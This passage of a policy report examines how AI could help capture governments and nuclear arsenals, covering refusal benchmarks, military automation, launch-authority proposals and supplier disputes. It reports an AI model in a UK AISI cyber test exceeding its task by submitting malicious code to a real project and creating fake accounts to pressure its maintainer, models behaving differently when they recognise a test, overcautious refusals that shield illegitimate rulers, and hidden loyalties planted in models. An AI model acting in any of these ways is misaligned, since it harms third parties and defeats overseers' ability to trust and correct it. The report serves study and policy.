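The requests deliberately leave out how the user would take power, and taking power can be as ordinary as winning a rival's job, so this result does not mean that the models would help with three-quarters of coups. The models refused more often when a whole society would lose power, which is encouraging, but they still gave at least some help with more than half of those requests. The most cautious model refused about 35% of all requests and the least cautious about 1%, so a leader who could choose between models might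 pick a compliant one.

The political scientist Hall, in *The Dictatorship Eval*, used more blatant requests. In March 2026 he gave five leading models 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments, such as mass surveillance and the persecution of critics. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

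All five models nearly always helped when Hall asked for routine programming work on software with an obviously authoritarian purpose. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. A captured government would probably use AI in much the same way, since most of its staff work would look ordinary. Human officials can also miss or ignore the purpose of such tasks, but some would talk to colleagues and notice a pattern.

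Newer versions have replaced most of these models. Hall also relied on AI judges whose scores he had not yet checked against human ones. He points out that the test cannot show what an official or executive with special access could make a model do. A company can retrain its own models and rewrite its published rules.

One argument against making models refuse more often is that the same request might serve lawful administration or repression, depending on facts the model cannot see. If models refused anything that could be misused, private companies would in effect decide which instructions an elected government could carry out. Hall thinks both sides are partly right, and wants models to recognise what they are helping to build before anyone decides when they should refuse.

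### Refusals that protect people in power

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) reports that safety-trained models routinely refuse to help users get around rules, even rules imposed by an illegitimate authority. Such refusals would help a group that had captured a government.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) similarly found, in experiments on ten models, that Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than an otherwise identical one about a foreign or fictional country. Refusals depended most on whether the request would help people organise, and less on whether it criticised the government. The models refused more often even when people wanted to organise peacefully in support of the government. Coups often succeed because opponents cannot find out how many others agree with them, and a model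 that refused to help them coordinate would make finding out even harder.

Liu and colleagues cannot say whether Chinese regulation caused this pattern, because the models also differ in their training data and design. There is also weak evidence in the other direction, as Martorell and colleagues found that models refused slightly more often when the user already had more power.

An institution might be able to change a model's politics without retraining it. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models from China, the EU, Russia and the United States. Fifteen of them promoted more authoritarian views when given a simple authoritarian system prompt (standing instructions written by whoever deploys the model). This is some evidence that openly loyal AI may be easy to make. But expressing such views is different from carrying out an unlawful order. Also, without the prompt,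 the models gave far fewer authoritarian answers in realistic tasks than in psychological questionnaires.

### From answers to actions

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had a serious incident while testing several models' hacking skills. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had a task in a simulated network but could also reach the internet. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. AISI found no real-world harm.

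Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations. The model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes in its general releases.

AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. AISI had reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried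 out such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Nobody had told the model to attack these people, so the incident is not evidence of loyalty to anyone. But it suggests that a model's answers are a poor guide to its actions, which is a problem for every test that only measures refusals. A model on a military staff might correctly describe an order as unlawful and still help carry it out. This unreliability would also be a problem for a leader who wanted obedient AI, because a system that ignores the limits of its task might ignore the leader's limits too.

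Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as AISI warned in an earlier study of sabotage. Newer Claude models attacked less often when AISI replayed the July scenario, but they also stated more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much their conduct really improved.

### Whether copies of a model make the same mistakes

If a government replaced 17 staff officers with copies of one model, it might have 17 separate checks on an unlawful order or only one. Suppose the model refuses to help with 24% of power grabs, the average in PowerBench. If its answer depends entirely on the request, all 17 copies will respond alike, and the chance that any refuses is still 24%. If each copy independently has a 24% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is about 99%. Martorell and colleagues sent each request to each model only once, so their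 results cannot show which case is closer to the truth.

AuditBench provides better evidence, with every investigator a copy of the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Using ordinary chat, these copies found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. If each run had succeeded by chance at the average rate, both figures would have been close to 23. The copies therefore tended to succeed or fail together. This must be partly because one behaviour was harder to find, and human auditors might have struggled with it too.

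However, copies do not always act alike. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. This variation would give a government some protection against an unlawful order if one copy's refusal were enough to stop it, but much less if a leader could discard the copy that refused and use another.

Buying models from several companies might not make the checks fully independent either. The five models Hall tested came from different developers, but all had the same weakness when the authoritarian purpose was in the software. All 24 models in PowerBench refused power grabs most often and harmless gains in power least often. On average, American and Chinese models also shared a bias toward helping others take power from the United States.

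Changing the checking method made a clearer difference. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the same investigator a set of transcripts from another automated auditor. The investigator then found the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but the concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Its overall success rate fell slightly, but it missed different things, so using both methods would probably catch more than running either twice.

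## How AI is used in militaries and nuclear command today

No nuclear-armed state has publicly said that it lets AI order or carry out a nuclear launch. The US military uses AI to analyse intelligence and plan conventional operations, and has begun adding it to the defences that protect its nuclear communications from hackers. It is also preparing a new command for drones and robots. The new command could matter more to someone trying to take over a government, and the arsenal with it, than any software inside nuclear command.

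Sources disagree about how far AI has entered nuclear command. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or its formal decision-making. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to do so. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* also treats the process as under way, without adequate safeguards. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Scharre and Depp argue that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, but that work continues on the cybersecurity of nuclear communications.

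Some of this disagreement is about what counts as nuclear command. Software that protects a network from hackers is arguably part of it, but is not used to make decisions. There is much less public evidence about China and Russia, so nearly all the examples below are American.

### From early warning to launch

| Function | Confirmed use | Announced plans | Speculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Semi-automated detection and tracking of missiles | Software to filter out false tracks and combine data from many sensors | AI that judges whether an attack is real |
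| Intelligence analysis | Finding targets in the 2026 war against Iran | Software to find connections that analysts miss | AI output that shapes a nuclear decision without anyone noticing |
| Communications | Some AI in cybersecurity, extent unknown | No detailed public plan | AI that decides whether an order is genuine |
| Planning | Conventional operations | US policy encourages AI in strategic planning | AI that chooses nuclear targets |
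| Decision support | Recommendations to commanders in conventional war | US Strategic Command intends to speed up decisions with AI | An AI adviser to the president in a nuclear crisis |
| Launch | No known use of AI | None | AI that launches without a person |

Early warning already relies heavily on machines. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that American systems detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and that human operators interpret the results. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it was a missile. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, has announced plans for software that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence.

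Agahi suggests that AI could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of earlier missiles, or recognise a faulty sensor. Technical failures have caused several false alarms, so this could make accidental war less likely. But if the software replaced the operators, fewer people would be able to tell a president that a warning looked wrong. The senior officers best placed to refuse an unlawful order would also depend on the software to know whether the country was under attack.

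AI is used more extensively in conventional intelligence work. In the war against Iran that began in February 2026, the US military used it to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which greatly reduced the time needed for targeting. On 28 February, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi cites the strike as an example of what can happen when commanders rely on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. Poor intelligence could also mislead human analysts, but they have more time to check each target when they have to produce far fewer.

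Shanahan worries that AI tools could affect nuclear decisions indirectly. He mentions Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and uses AI to interpret images, and the language models that staff use to analyse missions. An analyst might ask a language model to summarise an enemy's troop movements. The summary could then end up in an assessment for nuclear planners, who would not know that AI had helped to write it. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. In 2025 he considered language models too brittle for this work. Models have improved a great deal since, which might make mistakes rarer but also make staff less likely to look for them.

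Decision-support systems turn large amounts of data into recommendations for commanders. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the AI policy institute IAPS, warns that they can cause misidentified targets or unintended escalation even when a person is formally in control. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement over one's own.

General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" and that AI would stay subordinate to human authority. In the passage Shanahan quotes, Cotton did not say which decisions he meant. The Arms Control Association fears that commanders under pressure will receive lists of algorithm-generated options. The president's black book already lists options, but many planners and lawyers worked on it, and any of them could have objected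 to an option. If AI wrote the options during a crisis, the president might be the first person to read them.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union found a way to reduce the number of people needed for a nuclear launch long before modern AI. Its Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, entered service in the mid-1980s. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes it as a semi-autonomous system that monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it could not contact the leadership, it automatically gave launch authority to the lower-level official who operated it, according to the paper.

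According to David Hoffman's history of the late Cold War arms race, the leaders first had to activate the system during a crisis. If it then lost contact with them and its sensors detected nuclear explosions, a small crew of duty officers in a deep bunker decided whether to launch special rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. A few officers could therefore order a strike that normally required the political leadership, the General Staff and a long chain of commanders.

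These accounts differ on whether the leaders had to activate Perimeter in advance, and other accounts disagree about whether it needed the duty officers at all. Hoffman found that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version but the leadership rejected it, though some popular accounts describe Perimeter as a doomsday machine that would launch by itself. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. Russia has not explained how it works today or whether it uses AI.

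If Hoffman is right, Perimeter would be a poor tool for starting a nuclear war, because it required signs that one had already begun. It is still an important precedent, because a state worried about losing its leaders accepted a system in which very few people, with no superior to consult, could launch most of its arsenal. The American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a similar system to deter an attack on Washington.

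Automation might also help a leader who doubts that his crews would obey. Schwartz and Horowitz gave British members of parliament and members of the public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on countries that come to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia automated it. A hypothetical survey is weak evidence of what a government would do in a crisis. But people who had just seized power would also struggle to make credible threats, since foreign governments would not know whether the nuclear forces accepted them. Persuading those governments that the weapons would fire without the crews' consent could help deter them from trying to remove the new leaders.

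Plotters would also need time and the help of many engineers to build such a system, so automation is more useful to an established ruler than to plotters in their first week.

### Promises to keep humans in control

US policy on AI and nuclear weapons is weaker than an outright ban. Congress set it out in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence law that President Biden signed in December 2024. Under the policy, AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". These safeguards include how weapons function, checks that messages from command authorities are genuine, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

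This principle covers the people who carry out an order as well as the president who gives it. But the section doesn't define a positive human action, set a penalty or make anyone responsible for enforcing the policy. It also encourages using AI in early warning, communications and planning. Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision, describes it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as keeping final authorisation under human control. That is narrower than keeping humans involved in execution, since a president could authorise a strike that machines then carried out.

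In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is not legally binding. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such a commitment, call it a valuable first step. Shanahan reads it as covering both the authorisation and the execution of a launch, but the White House's summary mentioned only the decision to use the weapons.

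France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the broadest promise earlier, in a 2022 United Nations working paper. They committed to keeping humans involved in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. This would cover intelligence and planning as well as the launch, although the paper does not mention AI. Shanahan notes that similar language appeared in the draft of an American-led declaration on military AI, but not in the final version.

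The US Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a stricter rule in its draft of the next defence law, which it finished on 10 June 2026. The draft would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would not stop AI from choosing nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Under the committee's draft, planners could therefore use AI to prepare a strike as long as a person decided to launch it.

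The Arms Control Association considers the "human in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient, because nuclear states have not agreed on what it means or how to enforce it. It wants them to make a formal, ideally binding commitment to human control. It also proposes technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading toward nuclear escalation. *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), another of its articles, calls for agreements that turn the principle into practical safeguards.

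None of these commitments sets a minimum number of people. A government could automate every step between the president and the missiles except one officer pressing a button, and still reasonably claim that a human controls the decision and that a human takes part in carrying it out. The two-person rule sets a minimum for launching weapons, but not for how many planners, lawyers or staff officers must be involved.

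The commitments also do not protect against a captured human decision-maker. They are meant to prevent a machine from starting a nuclear war, so they treat human control as the safeguard. Control by a president who had stayed in office by ignoring an election, or by an officer chosen for his loyalty to that president, would still be human control. The commitments could even help such a president slightly, because a system that refused all his orders might count as a machine overriding human control.

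### Robots and drones in conventional forces

The Pentagon is much more open about automating conventional forces. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 that he wanted to create an Autonomous Warfare Command for drones and other robotic systems. It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Combatant commands, such as Strategic Command, direct American forces in a particular region or type of operation.

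The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a memo of 30 November, obtained by the news site DefenseScoop, that gives the command until 1 October 2027 to begin operating. The Pentagon plans to discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress by the end of December and to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The officials setting up the command report directly to Hegseth.

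Creating a combatant command of this kind requires legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act. The project could therefore partly proceed without new legislation, though the idea also has some support in Congress. In its June draft, the Senate committee proposed a command for robotics and autonomous systems and, according to the Arms Control Association, urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

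The draft also includes safeguards requiring that people be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and take manual control, and that the systems record how they selected targets. The Pentagon's testing office would check that the weapons worked reliably, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. These rules would help most against malfunctions. They would do less to prevent a coup, because an officer who supported one could supervise a drone as required while using it to carry out the coup.

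*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) explains how automation could make conventional forces easier to capture. In the "loyal wingman" model, one crewed aircraft directs several autonomous drones, which replace pilots who could have questioned or refused an order. A larger drone might coordinate a swarm, and further machines might coordinate several swarms. Each step removes people who could stop an unlawful order from spreading. In the extreme case, one person would command a fully automated force.

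Suppose plotters need half of a fleet of 100 aircraft. If every aircraft has a pilot, they need 50 pilots to cooperate. If each pilot instead flies one aircraft and directs four drones, 20 pilots control all 100 aircraft, and the plotters need only ten. They would also have fewer opponents to persuade or intimidate. These numbers are invented, and real aircraft also need maintenance crews. Torges argues that the danger increases well before full automation, because it depends on how few people or systems control a decisive share of the force.

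Militaries still have good reasons to automate. Autonomous systems do not get tired, and a country whose rivals deploy them may feel it has no choice but to do the same. Concentrating control of these systems would also help foreign hackers, or AI systems with goals of their own, so governments have reasons to limit it besides preventing coups.

Nothing published about the new American command suggests that it is meant for use at home or will have a role in nuclear operations. The drones that armies buy for wars abroad are also not well suited to holding a parliament building or arresting ministers, but they might be enough to stop other units from intervening against a takeover. If the takeover succeeded, the group behind it would gain control of the nuclear arsenal along with the government, without having automated any part of nuclear command.

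However, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each of the armed services will set up its own component of the command. De Bruin's research suggests that rival forces give some soldiers a reason to resist a coup. If the services keep separate drone units under separate commanders, plotters would have to win over several of them, but this separation would offer less protection if the new headquarters can direct all the units through one system.

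### Companies that supply military AI

In 2025 the Pentagon gave the AI developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. For a while, Anthropic's Claude was reportedly the only advanced AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks. A company could disrupt military work by withdrawing its model, and a hidden flaw in a model could lead to bad advice in many offices at once.

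The dependence led to an open dispute in early 2026. In January, Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit any lawful use. Anthropic refused to remove its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended mainly for firms that might help a foreign adversary. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. The agreement permitted all lawful uses, but OpenAI said it kept similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

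Anthropic went to court in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation. The government had given the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, and in the meantime American forces reportedly used it in the war against Iran, which began the day after Trump's order.

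The Washington Post reported that, during the dispute, Pentagon officials asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. A defence official said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the Pentagon could call the company and work it out. Anthropic said this account was false and that it had agreed to allow the use of Claude in missile defence.

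The Pentagon argued that elected governments and the law, rather than private executives, should decide how the armed forces use their equipment. It also said it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or using AI weapons without human oversight. Anthropic argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law did not yet account for the surveillance AI made possible. The company did not claim a general right to approve military operations.

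Both positions have some merit on the risk of capture. A government that had removed the checks on its power could rewrite the law, and "any lawful use" would then permit whatever it wanted. A supplier's limit might still hold for a time. But voters cannot remove a company's chief executive, who could also drop the limit or enforce it selectively to help a political ally.

Supplier limits are a weak check on government because a government needs only one willing company. If each of four suppliers had an independent 50% chance of refusing an improper request, there would be a 94% chance that at least one agreed. Relying on a single supplier would make refusal more effective, but would also give that company far more influence. Using several suppliers makes a government less vulnerable to a secret loyalty in one model, but also makes it easier for the government to find a model that does what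 it wants.

A company that openly refuses to let the military use its model for surveillance can withhold a tool, but it cannot command troops, and people can criticise the refusal or challenge it in court. If a model that advises military staff were secretly loyal to its supplier, the supplier would have much more power, and auditors might miss the loyalty. The more serious concentration of power may therefore come from a supplier that appears entirely cooperative.

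### The case that AI will change little

Some evidence suggests that AI will have little effect on nuclear command. Scharre and Depp find that the Pentagon has other priorities. The always/never rule also sets a very high standard for software whose behaviour is hard to predict. Shanahan considers automated launch authority a grave risk, but one that is well understood and "relatively easy to proscribe". Leaders also have a selfish reason to avoid it, because a machine that could launch by itself would reduce their own control.

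Automating a launch would save little time or labour, since a few crews can already launch American missiles within minutes of an order. If most crews would obey a captured president, replacing them with automated systems would hardly change the outcome.

This argument is persuasive about the launch itself, at least in the United States. It is weaker for countries that keep warheads in storage, where more people have to act, and for the staff who assess warnings and prepare new plans. Governments can add AI to that staff work gradually, for ordinary reasons of speed and cost, without deciding to automate nuclear command. Shanahan himself expected AI to enter nuclear command systems over the following decade. The United States is modernising those systems now, so choices about which tasks to leave to people may last a long time.

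The argument also leaves out automated conventional forces, which could help a leader stay in power even if nuclear command stayed as it is today.

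## Proposals for making capture harder

Most people who want to change the American launch procedure worry about a rash president rather than one who has captured other institutions. Most work on preventing AI-enabled coups barely covers nuclear weapons. To judge how well any of these proposals would protect an arsenal from capture, it helps to ask whose consent it adds, which route to capture it blocks, how much it would reduce speed or reliability, and whether a captured legislature or executive could remove it.

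### Certification by other officials

In November 2017, days after senators questioned Kehler about launch authority, Columbia University professors Betts and Waxman proposed a check on nuclear first use. Under their proposal, set out in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (2017), the defence secretary would have to certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general that it was legal. Either official could delegate this task, and the requirement would not apply during an enemy attack. Betts and Waxman would prefer the executive branch to adopt the procedure itself but think Congress could impose it by law, though neither has done so.

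Certification would give officers a much simpler test than they have now. An officer who received a first-strike order without both certificates could treat it as invalid without having to decide whether the strike was proportionate. Betts and Waxman write that this would "put insubordination on firm legal footing". Certification would also make it harder for a hacker, or a rogue aide carrying the football, to send a false order.

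The proposal offers much less protection against a captured presidency, because the president appoints both officials and can dismiss them. On 20 October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order that evening.

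Suppose each official who might hold the post has a 20% chance of certifying an unlawful strike, independently of the others. If the president cannot replace the first one, the chance of getting a signature is 20%. If the president can try five officials, it rises to 67%, and with ten, to 89%. An attorney general chosen for personal loyalty would probably certify the strike when first asked.

Dismissing officials takes time and attracts attention, which might give the vice-president and cabinet a chance to invoke the 25th Amendment. A law could also allow only officials whom the Senate had confirmed for that post to certify an order. This would rule out a hastily chosen replacement, but not a loyalist whom the Senate had already confirmed, and a vacancy could leave nobody able to certify a legitimate order.

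An official the president cannot dismiss would be a stronger check. The vice-president meets that condition but usually owes the job to the president. The speaker of the House is more independent, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot give one of its chambers a veto over executive decisions. A president could argue that letting the speaker veto a nuclear order would break the same rule.

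### Congressional authorisation for first use

Some members of Congress want a stricter rule. They first proposed it in 2016, when Barack Obama was president, according to the Council for Livable World's *Senator Markey and Rep. Lieu Introduce the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act* (2017). The latest version, the U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), would ban federal spending on a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike.

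Senator Ed Markey introduced the bill on 22 January 2025 with six co-sponsors, and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a House version the next day. According to the bill tracker wtfvote.us, the House version has gone no further than referral to two committees, and the Senate has not voted on its version. Senator Markey's office (2025) also drafted the restriction as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but the restriction has not become law. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. An earlier version had 82 co-sponsors in the House and 13 in the Senate, according to *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations*, an essay that opposes such limits.

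Under the bill, a president would need the votes of about 218 representatives and 51 senators to order a first strike lawfully. At present, a president needs nobody's consent to order a strike, and 34 loyal senators can prevent a president's removal by impeachment. A president who had captured both chambers could still get the votes for a strike, or have the same majorities repeal the law.

However, two of the president's own appointees would help decide what counts as first use. The bill covers any nuclear attack made before the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have confirmed to the president a nuclear strike on the United States, its territories or its allies. If both falsely confirmed a strike, the president could order "retaliation" without asking Congress. They would still have to deceive or win over the senior officers who see the same warning data.

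The definition could also cause trouble in a real surprise attack. It refers to a strike that has already happened, so it might not cover missiles still in flight, and it names no substitutes for two officials who might be dead.

A president might also ignore the law. President Trump attacked Iran in February 2026 without Congress's approval (Mascaro, 2026, *War powers debate intensifies after Trump orders attack on Iran*). In June, both chambers voted for the first time to end the war (Murray, 2026, *Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over his war in Iran*). Three weeks later, *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (Finucane and Bridgeman, 2026) accused him of defying Congress. A law specifically about nuclear weapons would be clearer than the general rules on war powers, so officers might be more willing to treat it as binding. But officers rather than Congress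 would have to stop a president who disregarded it.

### Surprise attack, deterrence and war powers

One objection to both proposals is that they would slow a president down during a surprise attack. Betts and Waxman address this by exempting retaliation. If an enemy only seems about to launch, the objection is much stronger against a vote in Congress than against certification. Two officials on a secure line might agree to a pre-emptive strike within minutes, while Congress would need at least hours, and its debate could warn the enemy. But signs of an imminent attack can be misleading, and American missile submarines could still retaliate if the president waited.

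Another objection is that the existing system works. *The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017), a reply to Betts and Waxman, credits it with helping deter nuclear use for more than seventy years. That record is relevant to deterring foreign enemies, but it is little evidence about capture, because no group has captured the American presidency in that time.

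Requiring a second official's consent to a launch would not necessarily make a deterrent less believable. Many nuclear states, though not the United States, give a civilian defence chief or the head of the general staff an important role in launch decisions, according to War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy. Requiring a vote in Congress would do more damage to the credibility of American promises to use nuclear weapons first in defence of an ally.

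Presidents could also object that Congress has no right to limit their command of the armed forces. The legal analyst DeRosa, whose views the Nuclear Threat Initiative summarised, notes that the Supreme Court has let presidents act in self-defence without asking Congress first. This supports a president's right to retaliate, but the law on first use is less settled, and Congress and the president both have substantial powers. Betts and Waxman argue that certification would help ensure that the president's commands are properly carried out. It would also leave the attorney general to decide when a president may act without Congress, so the law would not have to.

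If the attorney general were part of the group capturing the government, he or she could advise that the certification law was unconstitutional. Officers would then have an official legal opinion as grounds for ignoring it, and courts could not be relied on to settle the dispute in time.

War on the Rocks' *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* raises a different objection, that the best restraints on an irrational president are informal and mostly exist already. Submarine captains, for example, are expected to get in touch if an unexpected launch order seems out of character. This is a good reason not to expect too much of a new law. But a president who was capturing the government might have months or years to replace the people who provide these restraints, and a law could remain in force after they were gone.

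### No first use and longer decision times

Under a no-first-use policy, a state promises to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. China has promised this since 1964, and India has made a qualified version of the same promise. The Obama administration considered the policy but did not adopt it, and Betts and Waxman saw no consensus for giving up the option of first use.

A no-first-use policy would not require a president to get anyone else's consent before a launch, and the president who adopted it could withdraw it. It would do more to prevent capture if planners also removed first-strike options from the black book. A president who wanted to strike first would then need planners and lawyers to prepare a new option, and some of them might object. The main drawback would be for allies who rely on the American threat of first use.

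Giving presidents longer to decide would mainly protect against false alarms. In the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair warns that a short deadline can make a president "hostage to the protocol" and lead to hasty retaliation for an attack that never happened. More time would also help if a secretly loyal AI system had supplied the false warning, since people with other information could contradict it. The United States could gain time by dropping its plans to launch its land-based missiles before incoming warheads hit them. It would then risk losing many of those missiles and have to rely more on its submarines.

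This would do little to restrain a president who starts the process, who usually faces no deadline. Storing warheads away from their missiles would be more effective, because crews would have to reinstall them before a launch, which would take hours or days and alert many more people. A captured executive could order the work to begin, but could not remove the delay by signing a document. However, a rival might see the work during a crisis and attack before the crews finished.

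### Fail-safe reviews that cover AI

Fail-safe reviews are independent, periodic examinations of nuclear systems to find ways to prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called on all nuclear-armed states to carry out reviews that also cover AI. It argued that AI casts doubt on assumptions that older reviews may have relied on, for example that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. It also warned that developers of frontier models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

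A review would help find where software has replaced people before a crisis makes this obvious, but it would not slow down an order or require anyone else to consent to it. A review that looks only for unauthorised use could also approve a system in which a captured president faced no resistance, because the president's orders would count as authorised. To cover capture, reviewers would also need to count the people who could stop an order and check whether one official or supplier controlled several steps.

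Reviews depend on a government letting reviewers in and acting on what they find. A captured executive could choose friendly reviewers or keep their findings secret, so reviews would be most useful while the government was still willing to be criticised.

### AI systems that follow the law

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents in important roles, especially in government, should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. Such an agent would refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, no matter who told it to. Legal scholars once imagined getting AI to follow the law by translating statutes into computer code, but O'Keefe and colleagues think this translation is no longer necessary because AI models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts. They also want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents.

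If it worked, the rule would restore some of the refusals that a government loses when it replaces officials and soldiers with software. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers write a similar rule into their contracts with governments and into the documents that describe how their models should behave. They also recommend separate bans on actions that help a coup but may be legal, such as giving a model a secret loyalty.

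The difficulty is greatest in a constitutional crisis, when the system would have to decide whose view of the law to accept. Suppose the US vice-president and cabinet declare the president unable to serve, and the president disputes it. Most scholars think the vice-president remains in charge during the four days they have to repeat the declaration, but the 25th Amendment does not state this clearly. If both gave orders to the same robot army, a law-following system would in effect have to choose the commander-in-chief.

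Often, the system could avoid this choice by doing nothing until a court or legislature resolved the dispute. Robots that refused to move against a parliament would help prevent a coup. In nuclear command, doing nothing would bring back the always/never problem, so a government is much less likely to accept it there. The proposal therefore suits police, conventional forces and government offices better than nuclear launch.

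Law-following AI would also give little protection against a group that changed the law first. An AI system that followed Pakistani law, for example, would have to accept the army chief's new powers under the 27th Amendment.

### Loyalty audits and several suppliers

Auditors who can only question a model often fail to find a hidden loyalty, as experiments by Lamerton and Roger showed. Davidson and colleagues want independent auditors to see the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally also the training code, its change history, and logs of what researchers and AI systems did. If a company refused outsiders this much access, an internal team could examine everything while outsiders made a more limited check.

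They also propose ways to make it harder to plant a loyalty in a model. Different teams would write the model's rules, prepare its training data and train it, so that no single team controlled every stage. Several people would review the code. After training, the company would record a digital fingerprint of the model and keep copies in several places, which would let others detect later tampering. A separate team would then try to plant a loyalty and get it past all these defences.

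An audit takes place before a system enters service, so it need not delay a nuclear order. If deployment required the auditor's approval, a plotter would need one more person's consent. But an audit for secret loyalties does not stop anyone from using a system that openly obeys a leader, and a government could exempt its military systems from audits on grounds of secrecy.

Buying models from several suppliers can protect against a secret loyalty in one company's model, but how well it does so depends on how the models work together. Suppose each of three models independently has a 10% chance of being secretly loyal to someone. If any one model can act alone, there is a 27% chance that at least one disloyal model can do so. If all three must agree, the chance that all are disloyal is 0.1%, and they would also need to serve the same person. However, if each model wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate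 orders, requiring all three to agree would block about 3%. That might be acceptable for moving troops, but it is far too high for a nuclear order that must always get through.

The three models may also be less independent than they look. Davidson and colleagues point out that several arms companies could develop their products with AI from the same project, which would create a single point of failure.

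### Sharing control and access

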